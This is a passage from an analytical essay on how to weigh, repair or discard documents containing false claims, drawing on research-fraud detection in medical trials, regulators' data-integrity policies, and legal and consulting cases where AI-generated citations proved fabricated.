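Fraud is also deliberate. Stapel invented the results he wanted, so his false data were in the part of the paper that mattered most, whereas careless errors can fall anywhere. Fujii decided how much to make up, but an LLM's error rate does not depend on its user's honesty, and other people can measure it.

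The earlier calculation assigned a 1% chance to a report in which 80% of the claims are false. Fujii's record is almost exactly that bad, so reports this unreliable can occur, but his case doesn't help us judge whether 1% is the right prior.

### What patient records revealed

John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and editor whose statistical work had helped to expose Fujii, later measured how much the depth of a check affects what it finds. From February 2017 to March 2020 he examined 526 submissions to the journal *Anaesthesia* that reported randomised controlled trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance. For 153 of the trials he also had the individual patient data, usually a spreadsheet with a row for each patient. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020), he calls a trial a "zombie" if its false data would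 have justified retraction.

| What Carlisle could examine | Trials | With false data | "Zombie" trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manuscript and summary figures | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |
| Individual patient data as well | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |

The two groups differ. At first Carlisle asked for records only when something about a trial seemed suspicious. From early 2019 the journal asked for them on submission if the trial came from any of seven countries that submitted many trials: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. For trials from elsewhere, it asked routinely only after provisionally accepting them. So 44% is not an estimate for medical trials in general.

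A fairer comparison uses those seven countries before and after the change. According to the counts in his paper, Carlisle found false data in about 7% of their trials before it and about 40% afterwards. If the trials were equally bad in both periods, reading summaries caught about a sixth of the cases. This estimate is rough, because Carlisle may have become better at the work in the meantime and already had spreadsheets for a few of the earlier trials. If a check catches only a sixth of bad trials, 30 apparently clean checks would support an upper bound of about 60% on the share of bad trials, instead of 10%.

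Summaries hide a lot because a typical paper gives an average and a spread for only about five patient characteristics. A spreadsheet has thousands of values, and someone inventing data has to make them all look natural. Carlisle coloured the cells by value, sorted the rows and looked for repeated sequences. One trial, which he had edited himself, went through five revisions before the journal published it in March 2019. He then asked for its spreadsheet, and when he sorted the 536 rows by age, height and weight, copied blocks of data became obvious. In another case, he noticed repeated sequences only at the fourth revision, and the authors explained that an uncredited medical student had made up the data.

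Checking good records can still miss false data. Carlisle sometimes found false data on a second or third look, and he saw that three trials by the same authors shared patients, with details such as age and weight altered, only when he opened all three spreadsheets together. Ioannidis (2020), in *Hundreds of thousands of zombie randomised trials circulate among us*, an editorial on Carlisle's study, points out that Carlisle caught clumsy manipulation and that a more skilful fabricator could still have escaped detection.

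Surface features were little help in deciding which trials to examine closely. Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, re-examined 209 of the trials from the last year of the period. Editors had judged 35 of them bad enough to retract, and had patient data for all 35. Those trials had somewhat fewer authors and were all single-centre, but nothing else reliably distinguished them. A standard risk-of-bias assessment didn't help either, because it rated the worst trials as high-risk slightly less often than those with milder problems.

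For the 200-claim report, confirming that a reference exists is like reading a trial's summary. Comparing the figure with the source is a deeper check, and recalculating it from the source's data is deeper still. A reader who plans 30 checks might learn more from ten that go back to the data than from 30 that stop at the title, particularly if the generator is good at producing real titles. But deeper checks take longer, and Carlisle told Ioannidis that he spent about three hours on average on each trial with a spreadsheet.

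### Leaving doubtful trials out of medical reviews

Cochrane, an international organisation, publishes systematic reviews, which gather the trials on a medical question and often pool their results in a *meta-analysis*. Its reviewers can't run an inquiry like the one into Stapel's work for each doubtful trial, so they need a rule for trials that nobody has proved false. According to slides on the US National Academies' website, Cochrane's policy is to leave out retracted studies, and to leave out "problematic" ones unless someone resolves the problems. A study is problematic if there are serious questions about whether its data or findings can be trusted. Cochrane Canada's *Why systematic reviewers should lead the charge for research integrity* explains that such a study should contribute no results to the review.

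Under the policy, the critic has to raise a serious doubt but does not have to prove fraud. The trial's authors then have to answer the doubt. If the doubtful trial is already in a published review, Cochrane recommends that reviewers report it to the journal, update the review in full and check the other trials.

*INSPECT-SR* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool of the same name, which a large group of researchers developed to make these judgements more consistent. The tool has questions for reviewers on four areas: notices such as retractions, the conduct and governance of the trial, its text and figures, and its results. A reviewer might ask whether the authors registered the trial in advance, whether they could have recruited that many patients in the time, and whether the numbers are possible. Cochrane Russia's *New tool detects problematic trials before they distort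 evidence* stresses that the tool neither assumes misconduct nor requires proof of it. A comment on trials of spinal treatment, *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values*, gives a good reason for this approach, which is that only an investigation can tell honest error from fraud, and readers mainly want to know whether the paper is reliable.

Such tools can exclude many trials. In a 2024 assessment of 374 trials in 18 Cochrane reviews, Alfirevic and colleagues concluded that 95 merited exclusion. According to *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health*, excluding them changed 14 of the reviews and made an important difference to the conclusions or implications of six.

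### What changes when retracted trials go

The largest study of such removals is VITALITY, reported in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers found 1,330 retracted trials and the systematic reviews that had used them. They recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses, first with the retracted trials to check that they could reproduce the published result, then without them.

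Removing the retracted trials changed whether the result was statistically significant in 16.0% of the meta-analyses and reversed the direction of the effect in 8.4%, with at least one of these changes occurring in 20.6%. The size of the effect changed by more than half in 15.7%. About four in five meta-analyses therefore kept both their direction and their significance, which is a strong argument against throwing out a whole review because one of its trials is bad. The typical meta-analysis had one retracted trial, making up about a sixth of the total. Results were more likely to change in meta-analyses with few trials, and in 5% of the eligible meta-analyses every trial had been retracted, leaving no evidence.

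One of the worst examples is Carlisle's own 2006 review of drugs for nausea after surgery, which was Fujii's speciality. Across all 19 trials, patients given droperidol were 36% more likely to feel nauseous than those given granisetron. Only three trials remained after the retractions, and in those the difference disappeared. None of the eight trials on dizziness as a side effect of droperidol remained. A 2014 guideline that drew on the review still described the safety of such drugs as "well established", partly because of "valid meta-analyses".

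Xu and colleagues' figures measure how much the conclusions depended on the retracted trials, not how often those trials were wrong, because removing sound trials can also change a result. Results reversed direction about equally often whether the removed trials had been retracted for problems with the data (8.5% of cases) or for other reasons (8.0%). The researchers did not test the effect of removing the same number of trustworthy trials, so it is unclear how much of the 16.0% is due to false data and how much to having less data.

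Evidence from 68 seriously affected reviews also went into 157 guidelines and similar documents. Reviewers could have avoided some of this, since 38% of the reviews appeared after at least one of their trials had been retracted. Only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction, according to figures in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, a 2026 review.

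### When a drug company's data are false

Reviewers can drop one trial and keep the rest, but drug regulators sometimes have to decide whether to trust everything a company has submitted. In the late 1980s, investigators discovered that some American generic drug makers had bribed Food and Drug Administration (FDA) officials, and that some had passed off a competitor's brand-name drug as their own in tests. The FDA responded in 1991 with what it now calls the *Application Integrity Policy*.

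The policy covers fraud, bribery and untrue statements of material fact. The FDA's guidance for companies also includes data made unreliable by a pattern of errors, even if they result from incompetence or negligence. This makes the policy more relevant to careless AI use than the rule about lying witnesses is. When the FDA finds a pattern that raises a significant question about a company's data, it can stop the scientific review of the company's other pending applications, even those in which nobody has found a problem.

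From then on, the company must cooperate with the FDA's investigation, remove the people responsible from any role where they could affect the data, and hire outside consultants to audit its applications and find every instance of the problem. It must also commit to a plan for preventing more. The FDA then inspects the company to confirm that it has done the work and that the remaining data are valid.

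The FDA can limit the policy to one site. In February 2009, after finding falsified data, it applied the policy to the Indian company Ranbaxy's factory at Paonta Sahib, but not to the company's other factories. It stopped reviewing applications that relied on data from Paonta Sahib, but advised patients to keep taking Ranbaxy's drugs because it had no evidence that those already on sale were substandard.

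### GVK Biosciences and Synapse Labs

European regulators have twice dealt with an untrustworthy contractor that had tested medicines for many companies. To sell a generic medicine, a company usually has to show *bioequivalence*, meaning that the generic produces about the same level of the drug in the blood as the original. Companies often pay a contractor to test this on volunteers.

In 2014 French inspectors found that staff at a GVK Biosciences site in Hyderabad, India, had manipulated volunteers' heart traces over at least five years. The traces were used to check the volunteers' health. Regulators use separate blood measurements to judge whether a generic is equivalent to the original drug, and the inspectors had not shown that those were false. But the European Medicines Agency (EMA) reasoned that so many staff had taken part for so long that it could not rely on any data from the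 site.

The EMA reviewed more than 1,000 forms and strengths of medicines that GVK had tested. Over 300 stayed on the market because they had enough support from other sources. In 2015 the EMA recommended suspending about 700 others, though national authorities could keep a medicine available for a time if patients had no good alternative. To end a suspension, the company selling the medicine had to supply bioequivalence data that did not come from the discredited studies. In the notation of the streetlight example, the EMA set GVK's reliability to zero and judged each medicine on the other evidence for it.

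Spanish inspectors found irregular study data, poor documentation and poor computer systems at Synapse Labs in Pune. In December 2023 the EMA found adequate data from elsewhere for only about 35 of some 400 medicines and recommended suspending the others. It confirmed its general position in March 2024 after companies asked it to reconsider. A company could end the suspension by using other data to prove equivalence, and countries could delay it for up to two years for medicines they considered critical.

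The FDA took a milder course with the American generics that Synapse had tested. It told companies to repeat the studies elsewhere and withdrew the rating that lets pharmacists substitute the drugs automatically for the original, but it left them on the market for doctors to prescribe. This is a useful model for handling a doubtful report, because a reader can stop trusting it by default without concluding that it is wrong.

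In each of these systems, someone first has to find a problem. In most of them, anyone who wants to use the data must then show that it is reliable.

| Rule | Who has to prove what | How far suspicion extends | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stapel inquiry | Investigators had to find evidence of fraud | Everything by one author | A published finding on each paper |
| *Anaesthesia*'s requests for data | Authors had to supply records, and editors had to find the faults | One trial, with more suspicion of authors who had submitted false data before | Records that survive checking, or a credible explanation |
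| Cochrane's policy | Critics raise a serious doubt, then the trial's authors must resolve it | One study | An answer that resolves the doubt |
| FDA policy | The FDA shows a pattern, then the firm must show that its other data are valid | The firm's or site's other applications | An outside audit, a corrective plan and an inspection |
| European suspensions | Inspectors show that a test site is unreliable, then each company must prove equivalence | Every study from the site, whichever company paid for it | Adequate data from another source |

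None of the five applies claim by claim, because outsiders can rarely tell which figures in a bad dataset are good. Unlike arXiv's one-year ban, none of them ends just because time has passed.

### Sound work that gets lost

This much caution must lead scientists and regulators to discard some good evidence. Many of the 700 suspended products were presumably equivalent to the originals, and the EMA had no evidence that any had harmed patients or failed to work. Ioannidis recalls a case in which an entire research organisation lost the public's trust because one of its trials contained a small amount of fraudulent data. The trial's conclusions did not depend on the false data, and he thinks trust in the organisation's other trials should not have fallen at all.

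The screening tools are also fallible. In *Assessing the feasibility and impact of clinical trial trustworthiness checks*, Alteri and colleagues (2025) applied a draft set of the INSPECT-SR checks to trials in Cochrane reviews and had concerns about roughly one in three of the trials. They found many of the checks difficult to perform and thought they might sometimes have been too sceptical.

The usual defense of leaving out a suspect study is that doing so doesn't declare it false and often loses little precision. Suppose a meta-analysis has 16 trials of equal size and reviewers drop four. If all four were sound, the margin of error grows by only about 15%, because it shrinks with the square root of the amount of data. If all four were fabricated to show a 40% benefit from a useless drug, keeping them would make the drug seem to have a benefit of about 10%. Adding more trials of the same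 mixed quality would not remove that error, and would make readers more confident in it.

This reply is good when plenty of other evidence exists. It is much weaker for a question with only three trials, where dropping one may leave nothing useful. It is also weaker when nobody can redo the work. A company can repeat a bioequivalence test within months using a few dozen volunteers, but nobody can easily repeat a ten-year trial, and a researcher whose records burned cannot meet the burden of proof. Regulators accept part of this objection when they let critical medicines stay on sale.

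Ioannidis also gives the best argument for suspecting the rest of a flawed trial. Removing the known bad data and rerunning the analysis isn't enough, because even a complete spreadsheet doesn't show whether the researchers really assigned patients at random or kept them from knowing which treatment they got. A serious fault in the data outsiders can see is evidence that the rest of the trial may be faulty too, although he adds that nobody knows how strongly such faults cluster. Nor does anyone know how strongly fabricated references are linked to faulty results, because the audits of those references never checked the papers' results.

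Asking for data on every submission from certain countries, but not from others, burdens honest researchers there and makes dishonest ones elsewhere easier to miss. Carlisle wondered whether he had simply looked harder at trials from China and Egypt. *Anaesthesia*'s editors later avoided the problem by asking nearly everyone for data. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) describes 68 trials whose authors received such a request in 2023 and 2024, and 59 of them supplied data. Six teams found errors in their own manuscripts and asked to correct them before any editor had examined the data.

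## Deciding whether to rely on, repair or discard the document

A reader who has estimated how many of the report's claims are false still has to decide what to do with it. That depends on how much harm the errors could do as well as how likely they are, since an error rate that is harmless in a newsletter could be disastrous in a dosing guide.

### When to check everything

In his 1986 book *Out of the Crisis*, Deming explained how to choose between inspecting every part in a delivery and inspecting none. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) calls this the all-or-none rule, and Baudin (2017), writing about manufacturing, calls it a tipping point. For a report, let *k* be the cost of checking one claim, *C* the cost of letting a false one through, and *p* the share of claims that are false. Checking a claim costs *k* whatever the result, while leaving it unchecked costs *pC*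 on average. The reader should therefore check every claim if

*p* > *k*/*C*

and otherwise check none. Checking only some claims never costs least when the reader knows *p*, because each unchecked claim is the same gamble and, by Mood's theorem, the sample carries no information about the rest.

Suppose a check costs $8, and a false claim that gets through costs $100 more than one corrected in time. Checking a claim is then worthwhile if the probability that it is false exceeds 8%. Before any error is found, the two-state model gives an expected error rate of 5.2%. Undetected errors would cost about $1,040 and checking all 200 claims would cost $1,600, so the reader should check none. If a randomly chosen claim turns out to be false, the expected rate among the other 199 rises to 13.1%. Undetected errors would then cost about $2,600 and checking the remaining claims would cost $1,592, so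 the reader should check them all.

Deming's rule assumes a stable error rate that the reader knows. Here the 5.2% is an average of 1% for a careful author and 15% for a careless one, and a sample helps tell the two apart. Suppose that, before finding any error, the reader checks 20 random claims and checks the rest only if more than one is false. This costs about $800 on average, less than checking none or checking all. Once the reader has found the error, sampling saves much less. Checking 20 more claims and stopping if all are true would save about $100 of the $1,592.

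A false essential claim does more damage. If it costs $2,000, the threshold falls to 0.4%, below even the careful author's 1%. The reader should then check all 40 essential claims, for $320, before finding any error.

These costs can't be added together, because one false essential claim is enough to change the conclusion. The reader can instead compare the $320 cost of checking all 40 essential claims with the cost of acting on a wrong conclusion. Before any error is found, there is a 53% chance that at least one essential claim is false, so checking them all is worthwhile if a wrong conclusion would cost more than about $600. After the error is found, the chance rises to 91% and the break-even cost falls to about $350. A reader who cares only about the conclusion might lose just $20 from a false background claim, so checking such a claim is worthwhile only if its chance of being false is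 above 40%. That reader should check only the essential claims.

Imperfect checkers raise the threshold. A checker who catches 60% of false claims prevents only 60% of the damage, so the threshold becomes

8 / (0.6 × 100) ≈ 13.3%

This is slightly above 13.1%, so finding the error would no longer justify checking the background claims by hand. Cheap software lowers the threshold. Suppose a program costs $0.50 per claim, catches 60% of false claims and flags 5% of true ones, and a person checks each flagged claim for $8. Running the program on the whole report is worthwhile if more than about 1.6% of the claims are false, so it makes sense to run it even before finding an error.

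### When rewriting is cheaper

Whoever repairs a report has to pay for corrections as well as checks. Suppose each correction costs $60, and a person could write the report again from its sources, checking along the way, for $25 a claim. Repair costs 8 + 60*p* per claim, so rewriting is cheaper when

*p* > (25 − 8)/60 ≈ 28%

A report with 15% of its claims false is worth repairing, because repairs would cost $3,400 and rewriting it would cost $5,000. If 80% were false, repairs would cost $11,200, so rewriting would be cheaper. Someone who rewrites the report from the sources may also notice what the LLM omitted, such as the engineer's memo about the streetlight poles, and these figures don't include that benefit. Having the same LLM generate a new report costs almost nothing, but nobody has checked the new claims either.

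Most readers can't rewrite someone else's report, but a reader who needs one figure can check it for $8 and ignore the rest. If the checks would cost more than the report is worth to them, they can discard it without deciding whether it is true.

### Briefs that lawyers corrected and got wrong again

Repairs often fail because the author fixes only the errors that others point out. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (C.D. Cal., 2025), Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, received a ten-page brief with 27 citations in a dispute over an insurer's documents. He wrote in his order that about nine were wrong in some way. One lawyer had made an outline with AI tools, and lawyers at a second firm built the brief from it without checking the citations or knowing that AI had produced them.

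Wilner told the lawyers that he could not confirm two of the authorities. Later that day they sent a new version that left out those two but still contained about six of the other errors. In their email, they thanked him for catching the two and assured him that they had dealt with the citations.

Wilner had looked up only some of the decisions, so the two he asked about left out most of the errors. They were also strong evidence that nobody had checked the other 25. About a quarter of those were faulty, three times the 8% threshold, and a false citation usually costs a lawyer far more than $100.

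Lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), a campaign group, represented a woman who was suing Nevada brothels and asked Judge Andrew Gordon to reconsider a ruling against her. According to Gordon's account, quoted in *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (Masnick, 2026), one of the defendants pointed out misdescribed cases, false quotations and nonexistent sources in the motion. The woman's lawyers called these concerns quibbling. They eventually filed an amended motion, but it still cited one case that does not exist and another that does not address the point.

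Those two citations supported the argument on which the motion largely depended, which was that under Nevada law a contract made under threat is void from the start, rather than valid until the threatened person cancels it. An NCOSE lawyer told Gordon that without the two cases the substance of the motion "stands and is still arguable". But later in the same hearing, the woman's new local lawyer admitted that he could find no existing Nevada law to support the argument.

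Frankfurt Kurnit's *Deflection in the Face of AI Hallucinations Ends in Rule 11 Sanctions* describes another case, in which a proposed amended brief repeated at least one of the original's citation errors and a later motion cited an invented case. These examples can't show how often repairs fail, because a brief that lawyers correct properly rarely makes the news.

Deleting the suspect passages is safer than leaving them in, but it can hide a gap in the argument. In *Laguna HW v. Wilson*, discussed on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, lawyers asked to strike parts of their brief and promised not to add arguments or citations. If a remaining argument had depended on a deleted citation, a reader of the new version could not tell.

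### Consultants who said their findings stood

In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report on the computer system that automates welfare penalties. The department had paid the consulting firm Deloitte A$440,000 to write it. After Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, pointed out errors, Deloitte revised the report. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, write that Deloitte removed, among other things, a dozen references to two nonexistent reports attributed to a law professor and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte also disclosed in the new version that it had used GPT-4o.

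Deloitte wrote that the changes "in no way impact or affect the substantive content, findings and recommendations". The department agreed that the substance was intact, but neither explained how it had reached that conclusion. Deloitte's note, which the news site Region quotes in full, lists corrections to the references, the summary of a court case and the wording, but doesn't mention any test of the findings.

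Deloitte's statement is plausible for some of the findings, since an investigator can find faults in a computer system without relying on legal scholarship. But Deloitte used the LLM for more than references. According to *Deloitte will refund Australian government for AI hallucination-filled report*, it also used GPT-4o to help assess whether the system's code matched the requirements it was meant to carry out. Replacing the footnotes doesn't show whether that assessment was right. Someone would have to repeat it, or at least check a random sample by hand.

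Rudge told Tadros and Karp that nobody could trust the recommendations when the core analysis came from AI. In The Guardian's *Deloitte to Compensate Albanese Government After Employing AI in $440,000 Report* (2025), he hesitated to call the whole report illegitimate because its conclusions agreed with other evidence. The two views are compatible. The Commonwealth Ombudsman had separately found hundreds of welfare decisions unlawful, which is a good reason to think the penalty system had serious problems and to rely on the Ombudsman's report, but it does not make Deloitte's analysis more reliable.

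According to a letter from DEWR, Deloitte's staff at first described the errors as poorly transcribed citations and did not mention AI, though Deloitte later confirmed that AI tools had probably contributed. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) admitted that it had not followed appropriate review processes. That admission was much better evidence about the unchecked claims than any single bad footnote. The repair was also incomplete. According to the department's page for DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), a further corrected version replaced the revised one in February 2026.

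Rudge noticed that Deloitte had replaced each invented reference with several real ones, sometimes as many as eight. He took this to mean that the original claims had not come from any particular source. A real source added later can still make a claim credible, but it isn't evidence that Deloitte based the claim on that source.

Replacing an invented citation with a real one may not make the claim much more credible, because whoever replaces it is looking for support and will probably stop when they find it. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and such a search finds a supportive paper for 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones. Finding one raises the probability only to 60%. If a neutral search, which also counts contrary evidence, supported 80% of true claims and 10% of false ones, a favourable result would raise it to 89%. A fair test of Deloitte's statement would involve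 withdrawing every claim that had cited an invented source, tracing what depended on those claims, and asking someone who didn't know the original conclusion to search again.

Like the lawyers in *LNU v. Blanche*, others have defended invented cases by pointing to real ones. EDRM's *Is it OK if “Actual Authorities” Support the “Bogus” Proposition* (2026) reports that a federal court in Mississippi, quoting an earlier decision, called it "a stroke of pure luck" when real cases supported the point for which invented ones were cited.

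Deloitte's Canadian firm similarly told Fortune (2025) that it stood behind the recommendations in its report on health workers for the government of Newfoundland and Labrador, and that a small number of citation corrections did not affect the findings. Yet the report had used invented papers to draw conclusions about cost-effectiveness, so some of the false references probably supported essential claims. Brake (2026) reports in *Watchdog says it can't investigate Deloitte over use of AI* that internal emails later revealed Deloitte had helped draft the government's response to the newspaper that exposed the errors, so that response was not a fully independent opinion on the report.

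KPMG, another large accounting and consulting firm, removed its October 2025 report on customer experience and AI agents rather than claim that the findings stood, and said it was reviewing how it came to publish the report. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found that only five of the report's 45 citations accurately pointed to real sources. City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* adds that about half of the factual claims behind those citations appeared to be false or misattributed. GPTZero has a commercial interest in such findings, but UBS, the NHS and other organisations also said that the report's claims about them were untrue (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*).

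At that error rate, rewriting would be cheaper than repair under the costs assumed earlier. Withdrawal was also easier for KPMG than for Deloitte, whose client had paid for its report and was already acting on it. But withdrawing a report doesn't remove its claims from other documents. City AM found that trade publications and a Czech newspaper had already repeated some of them, and that ChatGPT and Gemini were citing them. A public list of the false claims would have helped others trace and remove them.

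Replacing references does not repair a document whose arithmetic is wrong. In 2025 Deloitte told Wellington's city council that it had 330 more staff than it needed. Council papers later showed double counting and an overstatement of NZ$21.5 million, according to News Wire's *Wellington mayor says large chunks of the $435,000 Deloitte staffing report* (2026). The mayor said that AI had written large parts of the report but did not say which. The double counting, whoever was responsible, should worry a reader more than the use of AI, because the recommendation depended on the report's numbers. Western Australia is seeking a refund from Deloitte for a universities report that had both fake references and wrong sums, according to Stanciuc's *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (2026).

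### Discarding a document without checking it

Editors of English-language Wikipedia normally discuss a proposed deletion for about a week. In August 2025 they agreed that administrators could delete a page without discussion if it has clear signs that an LLM wrote it and nobody reviewed it. The signs include remarks meant for the chatbot's user, references that do not exist, and nonsensical references, such as a paper on beetles cited in an article about computer science. A style that sounds like a chatbot is not enough, and neither is one dead link, because links break and people mistype them.

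Wikipedia's rule looks for signs such as invented sources and leftover chatbot remarks, which are strong evidence that nobody checked a document. But the rule goes beyond lowering trust, because it lets an administrator delete the page without finding out which of its claims are true.

The main argument for such a rule is that checking costs the reader far more than generating costs the writer. An LLM can produce 200 claims in minutes for very little money, but checking them at $8 each costs $1,600. When people had to write every sentence themselves, the effort limited how much unchecked text they could pass on to others. In *Lacey*, Wilner put the cost of his own work on the defective briefs at about $26,100, or nearly $1,000 per citation, though much of that was for the hearing and the orders.

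A volunteer's time is limited too. If checking a suspect page takes two hours and one page in five is worth keeping, each page saved takes ten hours of checking. If a volunteer could write an equally good page from scratch in six hours, deleting all five and writing a replacement would take less time, even though one of the five was sound.

One objection to deleting an unchecked page is that this also removes its true claims, which make up 85% of the total if 15% are false. The loss matters less for an encyclopedia, whose facts should already be in published sources, than for original data or a first-hand account that nobody can reproduce.

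A more serious objection is that people can avoid the penalty by hiding the evidence. An author who deletes the chatbot's remarks and runs a program to remove nonexistent references can keep every false sentence. If many authors do this, the absence of these signs will become weaker evidence that anyone checked the text. Wikipedia's rule covers only pages that nobody reviewed, so it formally doesn't add to the penalty for disclosing AI use, but an administrator can't easily verify an author's claim to have reviewed a page.

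Readers can reduce both problems by setting the document aside and letting the author restore it. They could ask for a source and the exact supporting passage for each essential claim, without penalising the author for saying that an LLM wrote the first draft. The author then finds the passages, and the reader only has to open each source and confirm that the passage is there and supports the claim. If this cuts the cost of a check from $8 to $2, checking all 40 essential claims costs $80. If the author also supplies passages for the background claims, the threshold for checking those falls from 8% to 2%.
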